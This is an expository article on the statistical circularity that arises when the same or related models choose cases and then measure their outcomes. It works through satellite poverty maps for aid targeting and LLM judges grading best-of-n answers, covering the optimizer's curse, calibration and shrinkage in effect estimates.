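# Circularity when models both guide decisions and measure their outcomes

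## How one model comes to choose and to measure

Organisations use predictive models both to make decisions and to measure the results. For example, they can use a model's estimates to choose which villages receive cash, and later to judge how well off those villages are after a year. They can also use a model's scores to choose which of several drafts a chatbot sends, and to judge how good that draft was. When the same model or two closely related models are used for both purposes, an error that affected the decision can recur in the measurement, which is then only partly independent of the decision. This circularity can make a programme look successful or a need look real when it isn't, and it can hide a real effect.

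An aid agency may have money for a tenth of a country's villages and no recent survey of most of them. It can use a map of predicted wealth to find the poorest villages and pay them. If a donor asks a year later how those villages have fared, the agency still has no survey, but it could answer with an updated map, which costs very little. Circularity arises when a single programme uses predicted wealth both to choose villages and to measure how they fared. Both uses already exist. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, list Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi as places where satellite maps have guided social assistance, and they cite other projects that estimate the effects of development programmes from predicted wealth.

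A company that develops language models is in a similar position. Its model writes several drafts of an answer, and the company uses a score to pick one. It then wants to know whether the answers it sends out are good. Experts are slow and expensive, so a related model grades the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes such an arrangement, in which Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the same company, rated transcripts from the training of Mythos 5.1.

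### From household survey to welfare map

A welfare map starts with household surveys. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme with US government funding, interview households in small clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. From the answers about possessions and housing, researchers can compute the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 to 100. According to Global Data Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about IWI*, a household at 0 owns none of the listed durables, has poor housing and lacks public services, while a household at 100 has everything on the list. The weights come from a principal component analysis of 2.1 million households in 97 countries. This method finds the weighted sum of many variables that captures the most variation among them. Because households keep televisions and flooring for years, the index tracks long-term economic standing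 and changes little after a bad month.

To turn the surveys into a map, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, averaged the index within each of about 70,000 clusters in 38 African countries. They paired each cluster with a series of daytime and night-light satellite images covering a square 6.72 km on a side. They then trained a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, to predict the index from the images. After testing it on clusters not used in training, they applied it to every populated place on the continent, including those no surveyor had visited.

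Their model explains 75% of the variation in wealth across the test clusters (an R² of 0.75), about as well as any published model of this type. Individual predictions are much less precise than one might expect from that R². The median 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten, is 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average neighbourhood, an interval of that width runs from 18.1 to 46.8, which includes both households with basic floors and few durables and households with a television and a refrigerator.

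Phone records can be used instead of images. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed a sample of mobile subscribers, matched each person's answers to their phone records, and trained a model on the pairs. The model then scored subscribers outside the sample for an emergency cash programme in Togo. Its predictions correlated with the survey values at 0.41 to 0.46.

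### How a language model grades

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score, rank or compare outputs. In the simplest arrangement, it gives a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written before the number.

A judge can also choose between two responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function that takes an instruction $i$ and two responses $r_m$ and $r_n$ and returns either $m$ or $n$. A single comparison gives a winner but no grade, so developers report a win rate over many comparisons.

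*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives its judge model the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, but not the candidate's identity. The model follows a rubric, scoring several dimensions that add up to 100 points. The total converts to the 0–18 scale of German law examinations, and 50 points is a pass. Human graders also marked a subset of the solutions for comparison with the model's scores.

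A judge given only a question and an answer can rely only on its own knowledge, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends including a reference answer for factual tasks. If the same model wrote the answer, it will usually still lack any fact it was missing when it grades.

### Notation

Three quantities are enough to describe both cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Aid | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
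| Y | True outcome | Household wealth | Whether the answer is correct |
| S | Decision score | Predicted wealth used to pick villages | Score used to pick a draft |
| M | Model-based measure | Predicted wealth reported as the result | Grade from a sibling model |

The error of the decision score is S − Y and the error of the measure is M − Y, with each number set against Y at the moment it refers to. (If a developer simply sends the first draft, there is no explicit S, and the probability that the model gave to that text plays the part.) The quantity that governs circularity is the correlation between the two errors:

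$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S-Y,\; M-Y)}{\mathrm{SD}(S-Y)\;\mathrm{SD}(M-Y)}$$

Here Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation, both taken across villages or answers. If the errors average zero and relate to each other linearly, the error to expect in M, given the error in S, is

$$E[M-Y \mid S-Y] = \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(M-Y)}{\mathrm{SD}(S-Y)}\,(S-Y)$$

Suppose a village's true index is 30 but its decision score S is 20, so it looks poorer than it is and gets picked. Suppose also that the errors in S and M are equally large in general. If the correlation ρ between those errors is 1, M is also 20, and the agency reports that it found a very poor village. If ρ is 0.5, M averages 25. If ρ is 0, M averages 30, which reveals the mistake. Circularity is therefore a matter of degree. If both models overstate every village's index by five points, that shared error does not change ρ,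 but it also does not change which villages rank lowest, so it does not affect the choice.

A donor usually wants to know not only the level of Y but also the treatment effect, the difference that the programme made. If Y(1) is a household's outcome with the programme and Y(0) its outcome without, the average treatment effect is $\tau = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same household, so a randomised trial assigns the programme by chance. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, and the later difference between their average outcomes estimates τ.

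In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) want to use one wealth map to measure outcomes in many such trials. Their proofs assume that the map's errors are unrelated to who received the treatment. This holds at the outset if a lottery assigns the treatment. Using the same map to choose villages violates the assumption, because villages whose wealth the map understates are more likely to be chosen.

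### How two numbers come to share an error

The simplest arrangement uses one model in both roles. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a training method for models that reason about sound, in which the critic is a copy of the weights that produced the reasoning. The critic compares candidate chains of reasoning in pairs, and the method adds each candidate's average result to a separate reward for the outcome. The outcome reward gives the final answers an outside check. But the critic's role is to distinguish between candidates with the same outcome reward, and nothing outside the model checks its judgment of which reasoning is better.

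The next closest case to one model doing both jobs is two models from the same family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, point out that such models typically share an architecture and learn from heavily overlapping data, which gives them similar preferences. They also found that a judge's bias towards a related model increases the more closely the two are related. This contributes to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own or its family's output higher than quality warrants.

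In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if models picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8.

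Two models can also share an error through their inputs. A satellite image shows roofs, roads and lights, but not savings. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock found that much of the accuracy of satellite-based wealth maps comes from telling town from countryside. In all ten countries they studied, the maps ranked places substantially less accurately within urban areas, within rural areas, or within both, than across the whole country. Predictions were also too low on average for urban areas and too high for rural ones. An agency that commissions a second model from a different team, using the same images, should expect it to be wrong about many of the same villages.

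Two separate models can also share errors because they were trained on the same kind of labels, which is easy to overlook. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (Antar, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) estimated the local effects of World Bank and Chinese projects using an earlier satellite map of the International Wealth Index, produced by a model trained on 57,195 survey clusters. The newer model from *Beyond Point Predictions* was trained on the same index from the same survey programme, at the same 6.72 km scale. If an agency chose neighbourhoods with the newer model and measured progress with the older map, it could cite two models and two publications, but any fault in the index or the surveys would affect both.

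The labels can themselves be proxies. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues could not measure consumption in their phone survey in Togo, so they used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from simpler household facts and captures about 48% of its variation. They used the formula's values both to train the phone model and to evaluate its targeting. This kind of comparison cannot reveal the formula's own errors about who is poor.

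One model may also have been trained on another's output. Li and colleagues call this inheritance, a term they use both for fine-tuning an existing model and for training a new one on the older one's output. The inherited traits can be as minor as format and wording, and a judge model with the same ancestry then favors them. Outsiders can seldom trace the link, because most developers do not disclose their training data. Anthropic does state that the training mix for Mythos 5.1 included "synthetic data generated by other models".

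Using a model from an unrelated company to measure outcomes helps, but it doesn't fully remove the circularity. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide, even across companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

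Models that map welfare also share errors, because their predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do. This tendency, called shrinkage, means that a typical model overstates the wealth of the poorest villages and understates that of the richest, so any two such models err in the same direction at both ends of the scale. If a prediction is $kY + m + e$, where $Y$ is the true value, $k$ is below 1, $m$ is a constant and $e$ is noise, then its error contains the term $(k-1)Y$. The error of every other model that shrinks contains a term of the same form. For two well-calibrated models with an R² of 0.75 each and unrelated noise, shrinkage alone produces a correlation of ρ = 0.25 between their errors.

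### What circularity is not

A model can be badly wrong without any circularity. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses data from Togo to compare cash transfers set from satellite features alone with transfers set from survey answers. The satellite version costs 18% more because its scores are inaccurate, and the extra cost is visible because the results were measured with household surveys. If they had been measured with satellite data, part of the 18% would probably have gone undetected, though the money would still have been wasted. Conversely, two very accurate models can share all of their few errors, in which case ρ is high but the harm is small.

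It is also not circularity when a decision changes the outcome. If a village stood at 20 before a cash programme and surveyors find it at 27 afterwards, Y itself has risen, as intended. Likewise, a developer who trains a model on its grades changes the answers it will give later, sometimes for the better. Independent observers with their own instruments would record such changes, but they would find no change matching a shared error, which distorts M and leaves Y as it was. A programme can both change Y and distort M, so a donor cannot tell from a rise in M alone which of them occurred.

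An agency may use one model both to choose and to measure as long as somebody also observes the outcome independently. For example, it can pick villages from a map and forecast their progress from the same map, provided that it reports the result surveyors found. Errors in the map will still send some money to the wrong villages, but the surveyors' figures will reflect this. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues simulated a similar scheme, which excludes neighbourhoods the model confidently places above the poverty line, pays those it confidently places below it, and sends surveyors to the doubtful ones. They used survey data kept out of training to adjust the model's intervals, so that the share of eligible neighbourhoods the scheme misses stays within a limit the policy-maker sets in advance. Similarly, a model can both write programs and rate them if the published figure is the share that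 pass a test suite.

A measurement can be independent without being very accurate, as long as its errors are unrelated to the errors in S. A household survey with plenty of random noise meets this condition, and the noise averages out over many households. An expert's rating does not meet it if the expert saw the model's score first, however good the expert is. A survey can also fail if the model trained on it, because a model partly fits the chance features of its training sample, which then affect both S and the survey used to check it. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues guarded against this by training, calibrating and testing on separate groups of neighbourhoods, far enough apart that no satellite image covered parts of two groups.

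## What happens when cases are selected on a score that contains error

Even if the errors in a welfare map average zero across a country, they may not average zero across the villages an agency picks from it. The agency picks the villages with the lowest scores, and low scores are more likely than others to contain negative errors. The chosen group therefore looks poorer than it is. How poor the group looks a year later depends on how much of that error the second measurement shares.

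### Why a low score tends to contain a low error

Suppose that wealth across villages follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and that the decision score S equals true wealth Y plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A village that scores 30 could have a true wealth of 33 and an error of −3, or a true wealth of 27 and an error of +3. The two errors are equally common, but there are about 3.3 times as many villages at 33 as at 27, because 33 is closer to the mean of 50. Most villages that score 30 are therefore richer than their score suggests, and their average true wealth is 34.

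For normal distributions the general rule is

$$E[Y \mid S] = \mu + h\,(S-\mu), \qquad h = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

where μ is the average wealth, σ_Y the standard deviation of wealth and σ_u that of the noise. The reliability h is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, here 100/125 or 0.8. On average, then, a fifth of a village's distance from the national average is error.

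Suppose the agency pays the lowest-scored 20% of villages. The scores have a standard deviation of 11.2, and the lowest fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen villages have an average score of about 34.3. That is 15.7 points below the national average. Four fifths of that gap, or 12.5 points, is real, so their true average is about 37.5. The other 3.1 points are error. Stricter selection increases the error, which would average 4.6 points if the agency could pay only the lowest 5%.

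In decision theory this is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described for a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs no normal distribution. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

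$$S_c - Y_c \;\ge\; S_c - Y_b \;\ge\; S_b - Y_b$$

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The last term is the error for one fixed option and averages zero, so the error for the chosen option must average zero or more. An agency looking for the lowest wealth gets the same result with the signs reversed.

The curse grows with the number of options. If all of them are equally good, the overstatement averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options differ, because the decision maker then more often picks the best one, whose estimate is unbiased. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler (2006) first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they corrected the overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54 after finding a mistake in their simulation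 (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

The winner's curse is a closely related effect in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

### Measuring the chosen villages again

Suppose the cash has no effect. Surveyors visit the chosen villages a year later and find an average of 37.5. If the agency compares this with the 34.3 on its map, it will report a gain of about 3.1 points that never happened. This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton first described it when he discovered that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. The false gain comes from using the decision score as the baseline, not from any mistake by the surveyors.

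The agency might instead take its follow-up figure M from a model. If the errors in M are as large as those in S and correlate with them at ρ, then M should contain a fraction ρ of the selected error. The average of M is then 37.5 − 3.1ρ, and the apparent gain is 3.1(1 − ρ).

| Follow-up measurement | ρ | Average at follow-up | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | 0 | 37.5 | 3.1 |
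| Related model | 0.6 | 35.6 | 1.3 |
| Same model with the same errors | 1 | 34.3 | 0 |

Full reuse happens to give the correct change, zero, but it gets the level wrong, and comparing the two years doesn't reveal the error. If the poverty line is 40, the map shows the group's average 5.7 points below the line in both years, when the true shortfall is 2.5. A donor who set the next budget by the map's figure would provide more than twice the amount needed to bring the average up to the line.

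An apparent gain of 1.3 points could come from a useless programme and a follow-up model with ρ = 0.6, or from a programme that really added 1.3 points and a model that repeated all its old errors. (The second reading assumes that the model registers the whole improvement, and predicted outcomes often register only part of it.)

### A comparison group chosen by the same rule

A lottery among the lowest-scored fifth solves this problem. If the agency pays a randomly chosen half of those villages and only observes the rest, the errors in S average −3.1 in both halves. The errors therefore add 3.1(1 − ρ) points to the apparent gain in each half, and subtracting the unpaid half's gain from the paid half's leaves the treatment effect. The agency does not need to know ρ, provided that the payments do not change the model's errors.

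*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* explains that people usually seek treatment when their symptoms are particularly severe, so they tend to improve even on a useless treatment. Patients on a placebo improve in the same way, so medical researchers compare treated patients with a placebo group partly to remove this improvement from the measured effect.

The comparison group has to be selected by the same rule as the paid villages. Suppose the agency compares the paid villages with the next-poorest fifth, using its map as the baseline and surveyors for the follow-up. The map understates the wealth of the next-poorest fifth by 1.2 points on average, so they appear to gain 1.2 points while the paid villages appear to gain 3.1. A programme with no effect then appears to have one of 1.9 points. If the agency instead compares the paid villages with all the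 unpaid ones, the false effect grows to 3.9 points, because the map overstates the unpaid villages' wealth by 0.8 points on average and they appear to lose that much.

Chile's 900 Schools Program allocated resources by cutoffs in schools' average test scores. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, showed that temporary noise in those averages led conventional methods to overstate the impact of such programmes. They instead used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it. In the village example, the cutoff is a score of 40.6. Villages just either side of it have nearly the same score and therefore nearly the same expected error, about −1.9, so comparing them cancels the false gain without a lottery. However, the design estimates the effect only for villages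 near the cutoff.

Neither design corrects the estimated level of poverty. The paid and unpaid halves of the lottery both still look 3.1 points poorer on the map than they are. This matters if the agency also uses the map to report the amount of need.

### The best of sixteen answers

The same calculation applies, with a larger error, when a language-model company draws 16 answers to a question and sends the one its LLM judge scores highest. If the quality of the answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds an independent error with standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.5. Quality accounts for only half the variance in the scores (a reliability of one half), so the true quality of the winning answer averages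 about 1.25.

The company should still pick the answer with the highest score, even though that score overstates the answer's quality. A random answer would have an average quality of 0, and the answer picked by a perfect judge would average 1.77. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes how much the chosen option's value is overstated from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. Here the overstatement is 1.25 and the regret is about 0.5. In the paper's simulations of experiments, choosing the option with the highest raw average worked best for keeping regret low, while the best way to correct the overstatement depended on how much the options differed.

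Suppose the company has a second judge grade the answer it sent, and this judge's errors are as large as the first judge's and correlate with them at 0.6. The new grade averages 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25, or about 2.0. Using the second judge removes only the part of the error that the judges don't share, 0.5 out of 1.25. If the company compares this grade with those of unselected answers, which average 0 with either judge, it will report an improvement of 2.0 when the real one is 1.25. A comparison with another system that also sends whichever of 16 answers the first judge scores highest would be fair as long as both judges make the same kinds of error about both systems' answers, a condition that self-preference violates.

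Real judges can be much weaker than the one in the worked example. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, which is the correlation that matters when choosing between them. Picking the highest-scored response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.71 and achieves 71%.

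Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested how well this theory predicts the overstatement. Small Qwen language models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the system kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one. The scores contained error because they were based on a small number of test questions. With 16 questions, the gains measured in the first round exceeded the gains on 600 separate questions by an average of 9.1 percentage points, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions the overstatement was 3.2 points against a prediction of 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. The predictions were close on average, but for one model and task with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a prediction of 7.0.

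The same thing happens when people choose between models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot ranking 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The top two models had each solved 79.2% of the problems, and the researchers estimated that luck in the sample of problems had raised this score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

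Using more problems reduces the error in scores that comes from luck, but it does not remove a judge's bias toward a certain style, because that bias affects the scores on the new problems too.

### The exception: calibrated scores

Selection does not bias the average if the score is calibrated, meaning that the cases with a score of s have a true average of s. In the example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain. If the truth matches the score on average at every value, it also matches over any set A of values that an agency selects:

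$$E[Y \mid S=s]=s \;\text{ for all } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E[Y \mid S\in A]=E[S \mid S\in A]$$

This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, which affects even unbiased estimates, because an unbiased score can be uncalibrated. The village score is unbiased, since villages with a true wealth of 30 score 30 on average, but it is not calibrated, since villages that score 30 have an average wealth of 34. The agency can calibrate it by replacing each score S with 50 + 0.8(S − 50). The order of the villages stays the same, so the agency pays the same ones, but their average score is now 37.5, which matches their average wealth. In the judge example, halving every score calibrates the scores.

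Smith and Winkler recommend essentially this adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how the true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge is supposed to come from. When there are many cases, much of it can come from the scores themselves. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse in genetic association studies* describes Tweedie's formula, which for normally distributed noise gives

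$$E[Y \mid S=s] = s + \sigma_u^2\,\frac{d}{ds}\log p(s)$$

where p(s) is the density of scores at s. In the village example the second term is −0.2(s − 50), the same correction as before. The analyst needs to know how large the noise is, but not how true wealth is distributed.

If some scores are noisier than others, calibration also changes who receives money. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) simulated cash transfers with household surveys from nine African countries. One rule treated predicted consumption as exact, so it concentrated the budget on the households with the largest predicted shortfalls, even though those shortfalls were often partly noise. Another rule first adjusted each prediction for its precision and reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same budget.

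Calibration does not make a score informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a predictor can be calibrated even if it ignores its input. For example, a map that gave every village the mean wealth of 50 would be calibrated. Calibration also removes selection bias only from the score used to select the cases. A second map, calibrated in the same way but with unrelated noise, would put the chosen villages at 40.0 on average instead of their true average of 37.5, because calibrated predictions shrink towards the mean.

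### How calibration fails

One cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training surveys. In new villages, those features only add noise, so the predictions are too spread out, and the villages ranked poorest are on average less poor than predicted. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates overfitting to the optimizer's curse, in which a decision rule optimised on one data set performs better on that data set, on average, than it does elsewhere.

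A calibrated score can also go out of date. Suppose that a village's distance from the national average shrinks, on average, by a tenth from one year to the next. The chosen villages would then rise from 37.5 to 38.7 without any programme. The gain would be real, and a comparison group chosen by the same rule would share it. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research by Hillebrecht and colleagues in Burkina Faso, where a proxy means test at first identified poor households better than community rankings did. Both methods became less accurate over time, but the test did so faster, and after one year the community rankings were better.

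Moving a model to a new place can even reverse the direction of the error. If the agency applies the correction above in a region where wealth averages 40 instead of 50, with the same spread and noise, it pulls every score towards the wrong average. The corrected scores overstate wealth by 2 points throughout the region, so need looks smaller than it is. The Poverty Probability Index is a short household questionnaire with versions for 60 countries. To try to guard against both problems, *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) requires each version to stay accurate across the different parts of a country and to be open to updating as conditions change.

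A score can also be calibrated over all cases but not within the group from which someone chooses. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference ratings. A judge could therefore look well calibrated overall mainly by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, but that doesn't help a company choose between answers to one prompt. Landesberg's figures imply that when the judge scored one answer 10 points higher than another to the same prompt, its reference rating was only about 4 points higher on average.

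## How predicted welfare misstates the effect of a programme

Calibration corrects the estimated average wealth of the villages an agency selects, but it also makes the effect of helping them look too small. In the earlier example, the agency calibrated its map by replacing each score S with 50 + 0.8(S − 50). If a programme then adds 5 points to a village's true wealth, the raw score rises by 5 points on average, but the calibrated score rises by only 4. Choosing villages by lottery does not solve this, because the calibrated score understates gains in every village.

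### Shrinkage in both arms of a trial

Pettersson and colleagues, in their work on using one map for many trials, prove a general version of this result. Let A be 1 for villages that a lottery assigns to the programme and 0 for the others. Assume that the model-based measure M follows the same line in both groups:

$$E[M \mid Y, A] = kY + m$$

Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

$$E[M \mid A=1]-E[M \mid A=0] = k\,\big(E[Y \mid A=1]-E[Y \mid A=0]\big) = k\tau$$

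The constant m cancels, and the last step holds because random assignment makes the difference in average outcomes equal to the treatment effect τ. When k is below 1, the estimate is too close to zero. A true gain of 5% can appear as 2 or 3%, so an evaluator may conclude that the programme did nothing.

Shrinkage occurs because developers train these models to minimise the average squared error. Pettersson and colleagues give the example of an image that looks like a place with a wealth index of 80, when the training data contain one such place and thousands with an index near 70. The model predicts a value closer to 70 because that gives a lower squared error on average.

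A more accurate model shrinks less, but accuracy has to be nearly perfect before the problem disappears. If M is calibrated, its covariance with Y equals its own variance, so

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = R^2$$

A calibrated map that explains 75% of the variation in wealth therefore captures three quarters of a programme's effect. The satellite models that Pettersson and colleagues trained on African survey clusters came close to this, with an R² between 0.74 and 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79. A second set, trained with an extra penalty for bias in each fifth of the wealth distribution, had a slope of 0.99 but an R² of only 0.67 to 0.70. A researcher who chose between the two sets by R² would have chosen the worse one for estimating effects.

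Shrinkage reduces both the estimated effect and the spread of the predictions, so it distorts the size of an estimate more than its statistical significance. With an R² of 0.75, the estimated effect falls to 75% of its true size and the standard deviation of the outcome to 87%. The ratio of the effect to its standard error is then 87% of what perfect measurement would give, about the same as losing a quarter of the villages in the trial. The confidence interval, however, is centred on the shrunken effect. With a slope of 0.79, a true effect of 5 points produces estimates centred on 3.95. If the standard error is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 4.5 and excludes the true effect. Adding villages narrows the interval around 3.95, which makes it even less likely to contain 5.

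The proof also assumes that wealth gained through the programme looks the same from above as wealth gained in other ways. The slope of 0.79 comes from comparing different places, and richer places differ from poorer ones in their roofs, roads and fields. If households spend a cash grant on televisions, the wealth index rises, but the image may not change for years. The slope for that programme could be close to zero instead of 0.79.

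### Programmes that change the image directly

The opposite problem arises when the programme is visible in the imagery. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a new road. If a model relies on roads to predict which places are poor, its predictions cannot show whether building a road reduced poverty, because the road would raise predicted welfare even if nobody's income changed.

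A formula with two terms covers this case. Proctor, Carleton and Sum, in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, derive it for regressions in general, and for a programme that some villages receive and others don't it becomes

$$E[M \mid A=1]-E[M \mid A=0] = k\tau + \delta, \qquad \delta = E[u \mid A=1]-E[u \mid A=0]$$

where τ is the true difference that the programme made and u is the part of M that the line kY + m leaves unexplained. The term δ is the difference in the model's average error between villages with and without the programme. It can have either sign, so it can hide an effect or create one.

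For instance, villages with metal roofs might score 10 points higher on a wealth index than villages with thatch, mostly because families who can afford metal roofs also own many other things. A model trained on those villages would add 10 points when it detects metal roofs. If a charity then puts metal roofs on every house in some randomly chosen villages, and this raises their true index by 2 points, the model's estimate will rise by 10. Random selection made the model's errors equal in the villages with and without the programme at the start, but the new roofs made them unequal. Proctor and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a trial gives people livestock and a model predicts their earnings. If grazing animals are associated with high earnings partly because people who earn more buy more animals, the model will overstate the earnings of everyone who received livestock.

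Choosing villages from a map can also make the follow-up model's errors differ between paid and unpaid villages, even if the programme leaves no visible trace. In the earlier example, where an agency pays the lowest-scored fifth of villages, the map's errors averaged −3.1 points among the paid villages and +0.8 among the rest. A related follow-up model, with errors equally large and correlated at 0.6 with the map's, would reproduce 60% of that 3.9-point gap, which makes δ about −2.3. A real gain of 2.3 points would then look like no gain, even if the agency had a sound household survey from before the programme.

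People can also change the error by adapting to the instrument. Proctor and colleagues reanalysed Baragwanath and Shinde's study of a Brazilian policy that blacklisted municipalities for stricter enforcement against deforestation. The government detects deforestation with a satellite product called Prodes, which misses clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. After the blacklisting, people cut more small patches to avoid detection. The policy's estimated reduction in deforestation was 0.50 percentage points in the Prodes data but only 0.40 in finer satellite data. An evaluator who used Prodes would have missed the same clearings as the enforcers.

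### Electrification in Uganda

Ratledge and colleagues tried to guard against both shrinkage and visible programmes when they estimated how the expansion of Uganda's electricity grid affected village wealth. They counted a community as treated if new distribution lines came within 2 km of it in 2011 or 2012, and compared treated communities with those that had no grid access by 2016. The available household surveys did not return to the same villages, so they could not show how a village's wealth changed over time. The researchers instead trained a neural network on satellite images and on asset data from 27,174 survey areas in 25 African countries, and used its wealth predictions for each year from 2006 to 2016.

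They left household electrification out of the wealth index to keep the network from treating electricity itself as wealth. They also used only daytime images, because night images show electric light directly. Each pixel covers 30 metres, which is probably too coarse to show poles and wires. To counter shrinkage, they added a penalty for bias in each fifth of the wealth distribution, which Pettersson and colleagues later tested too.

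The government had not placed the lines at random, so the researchers also had to estimate how the treated villages would have fared without the lines. Their main method, matrix completion, treats these unobserved outcomes as gaps in a table of villages and years, and fills them using patterns in the rest of the table. They estimated that grid access raised the wealth index by 0.22 units (95% interval 0.08 to 0.37), or 0.17 standard deviations of wealth in Uganda. With a network trained in the usual way, without the penalty, the estimate fell to 0.13 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.24). That network predicted survey wealth more accurately, but a reader of its results could have concluded that electrification had no effect.

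These precautions may not have been enough. When Proctor and colleagues compared predicted wealth with 964 survey observations from Uganda, they found a slope of only 0.56, so substantial shrinkage remained. They also found that the predictions understated wealth in electrified communities. Ratledge and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, that the network would overestimate wealth because of power lines. The published version of their study estimated the effect at 0.225 units, and an adjustment based on the surveys raised the estimate to 0.405.

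The adjusted figure is much less certain, however. Its standard error is 0.168, so the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.73 and includes the original estimate. Proctor and colleagues also could not measure the errors with the full set of controls used in the main analysis, because the surveys visit different villages each time. The evidence supports a positive effect of electrification on wealth, but the effect could be anywhere from less than half to about three times the published estimate.

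### When the outcome causes the image

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, trace the bias to the direction of causation. To predict an outcome from an image, a researcher learns from survey data how likely each outcome is for a given image, then applies those probabilities to a trial. This works if the probabilities are the same in the trial as in the survey data. But wealth affects the image, since households that become richer buy new roofs. The probability of each image for a given level of wealth should therefore stay the same, but a programme that lifts villages out of poverty changes the probability that a village with a given image is out of poverty.

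An example trial pays 100 villages and leaves another 100 unpaid. In each group, 90% of villages that are out of poverty have metal roofs, as do 10% of poor villages. Half the villages in the training survey are poor, so a village with metal roofs has a 90% chance of being out of poverty, and one without them has a 10% chance. The programme raises the number of paid villages out of poverty from 50 to 70.

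| | Out of poverty | With metal roofs | Predicted out of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid villages | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paid villages | 70 | 66 | 62.8 |
| Difference | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |

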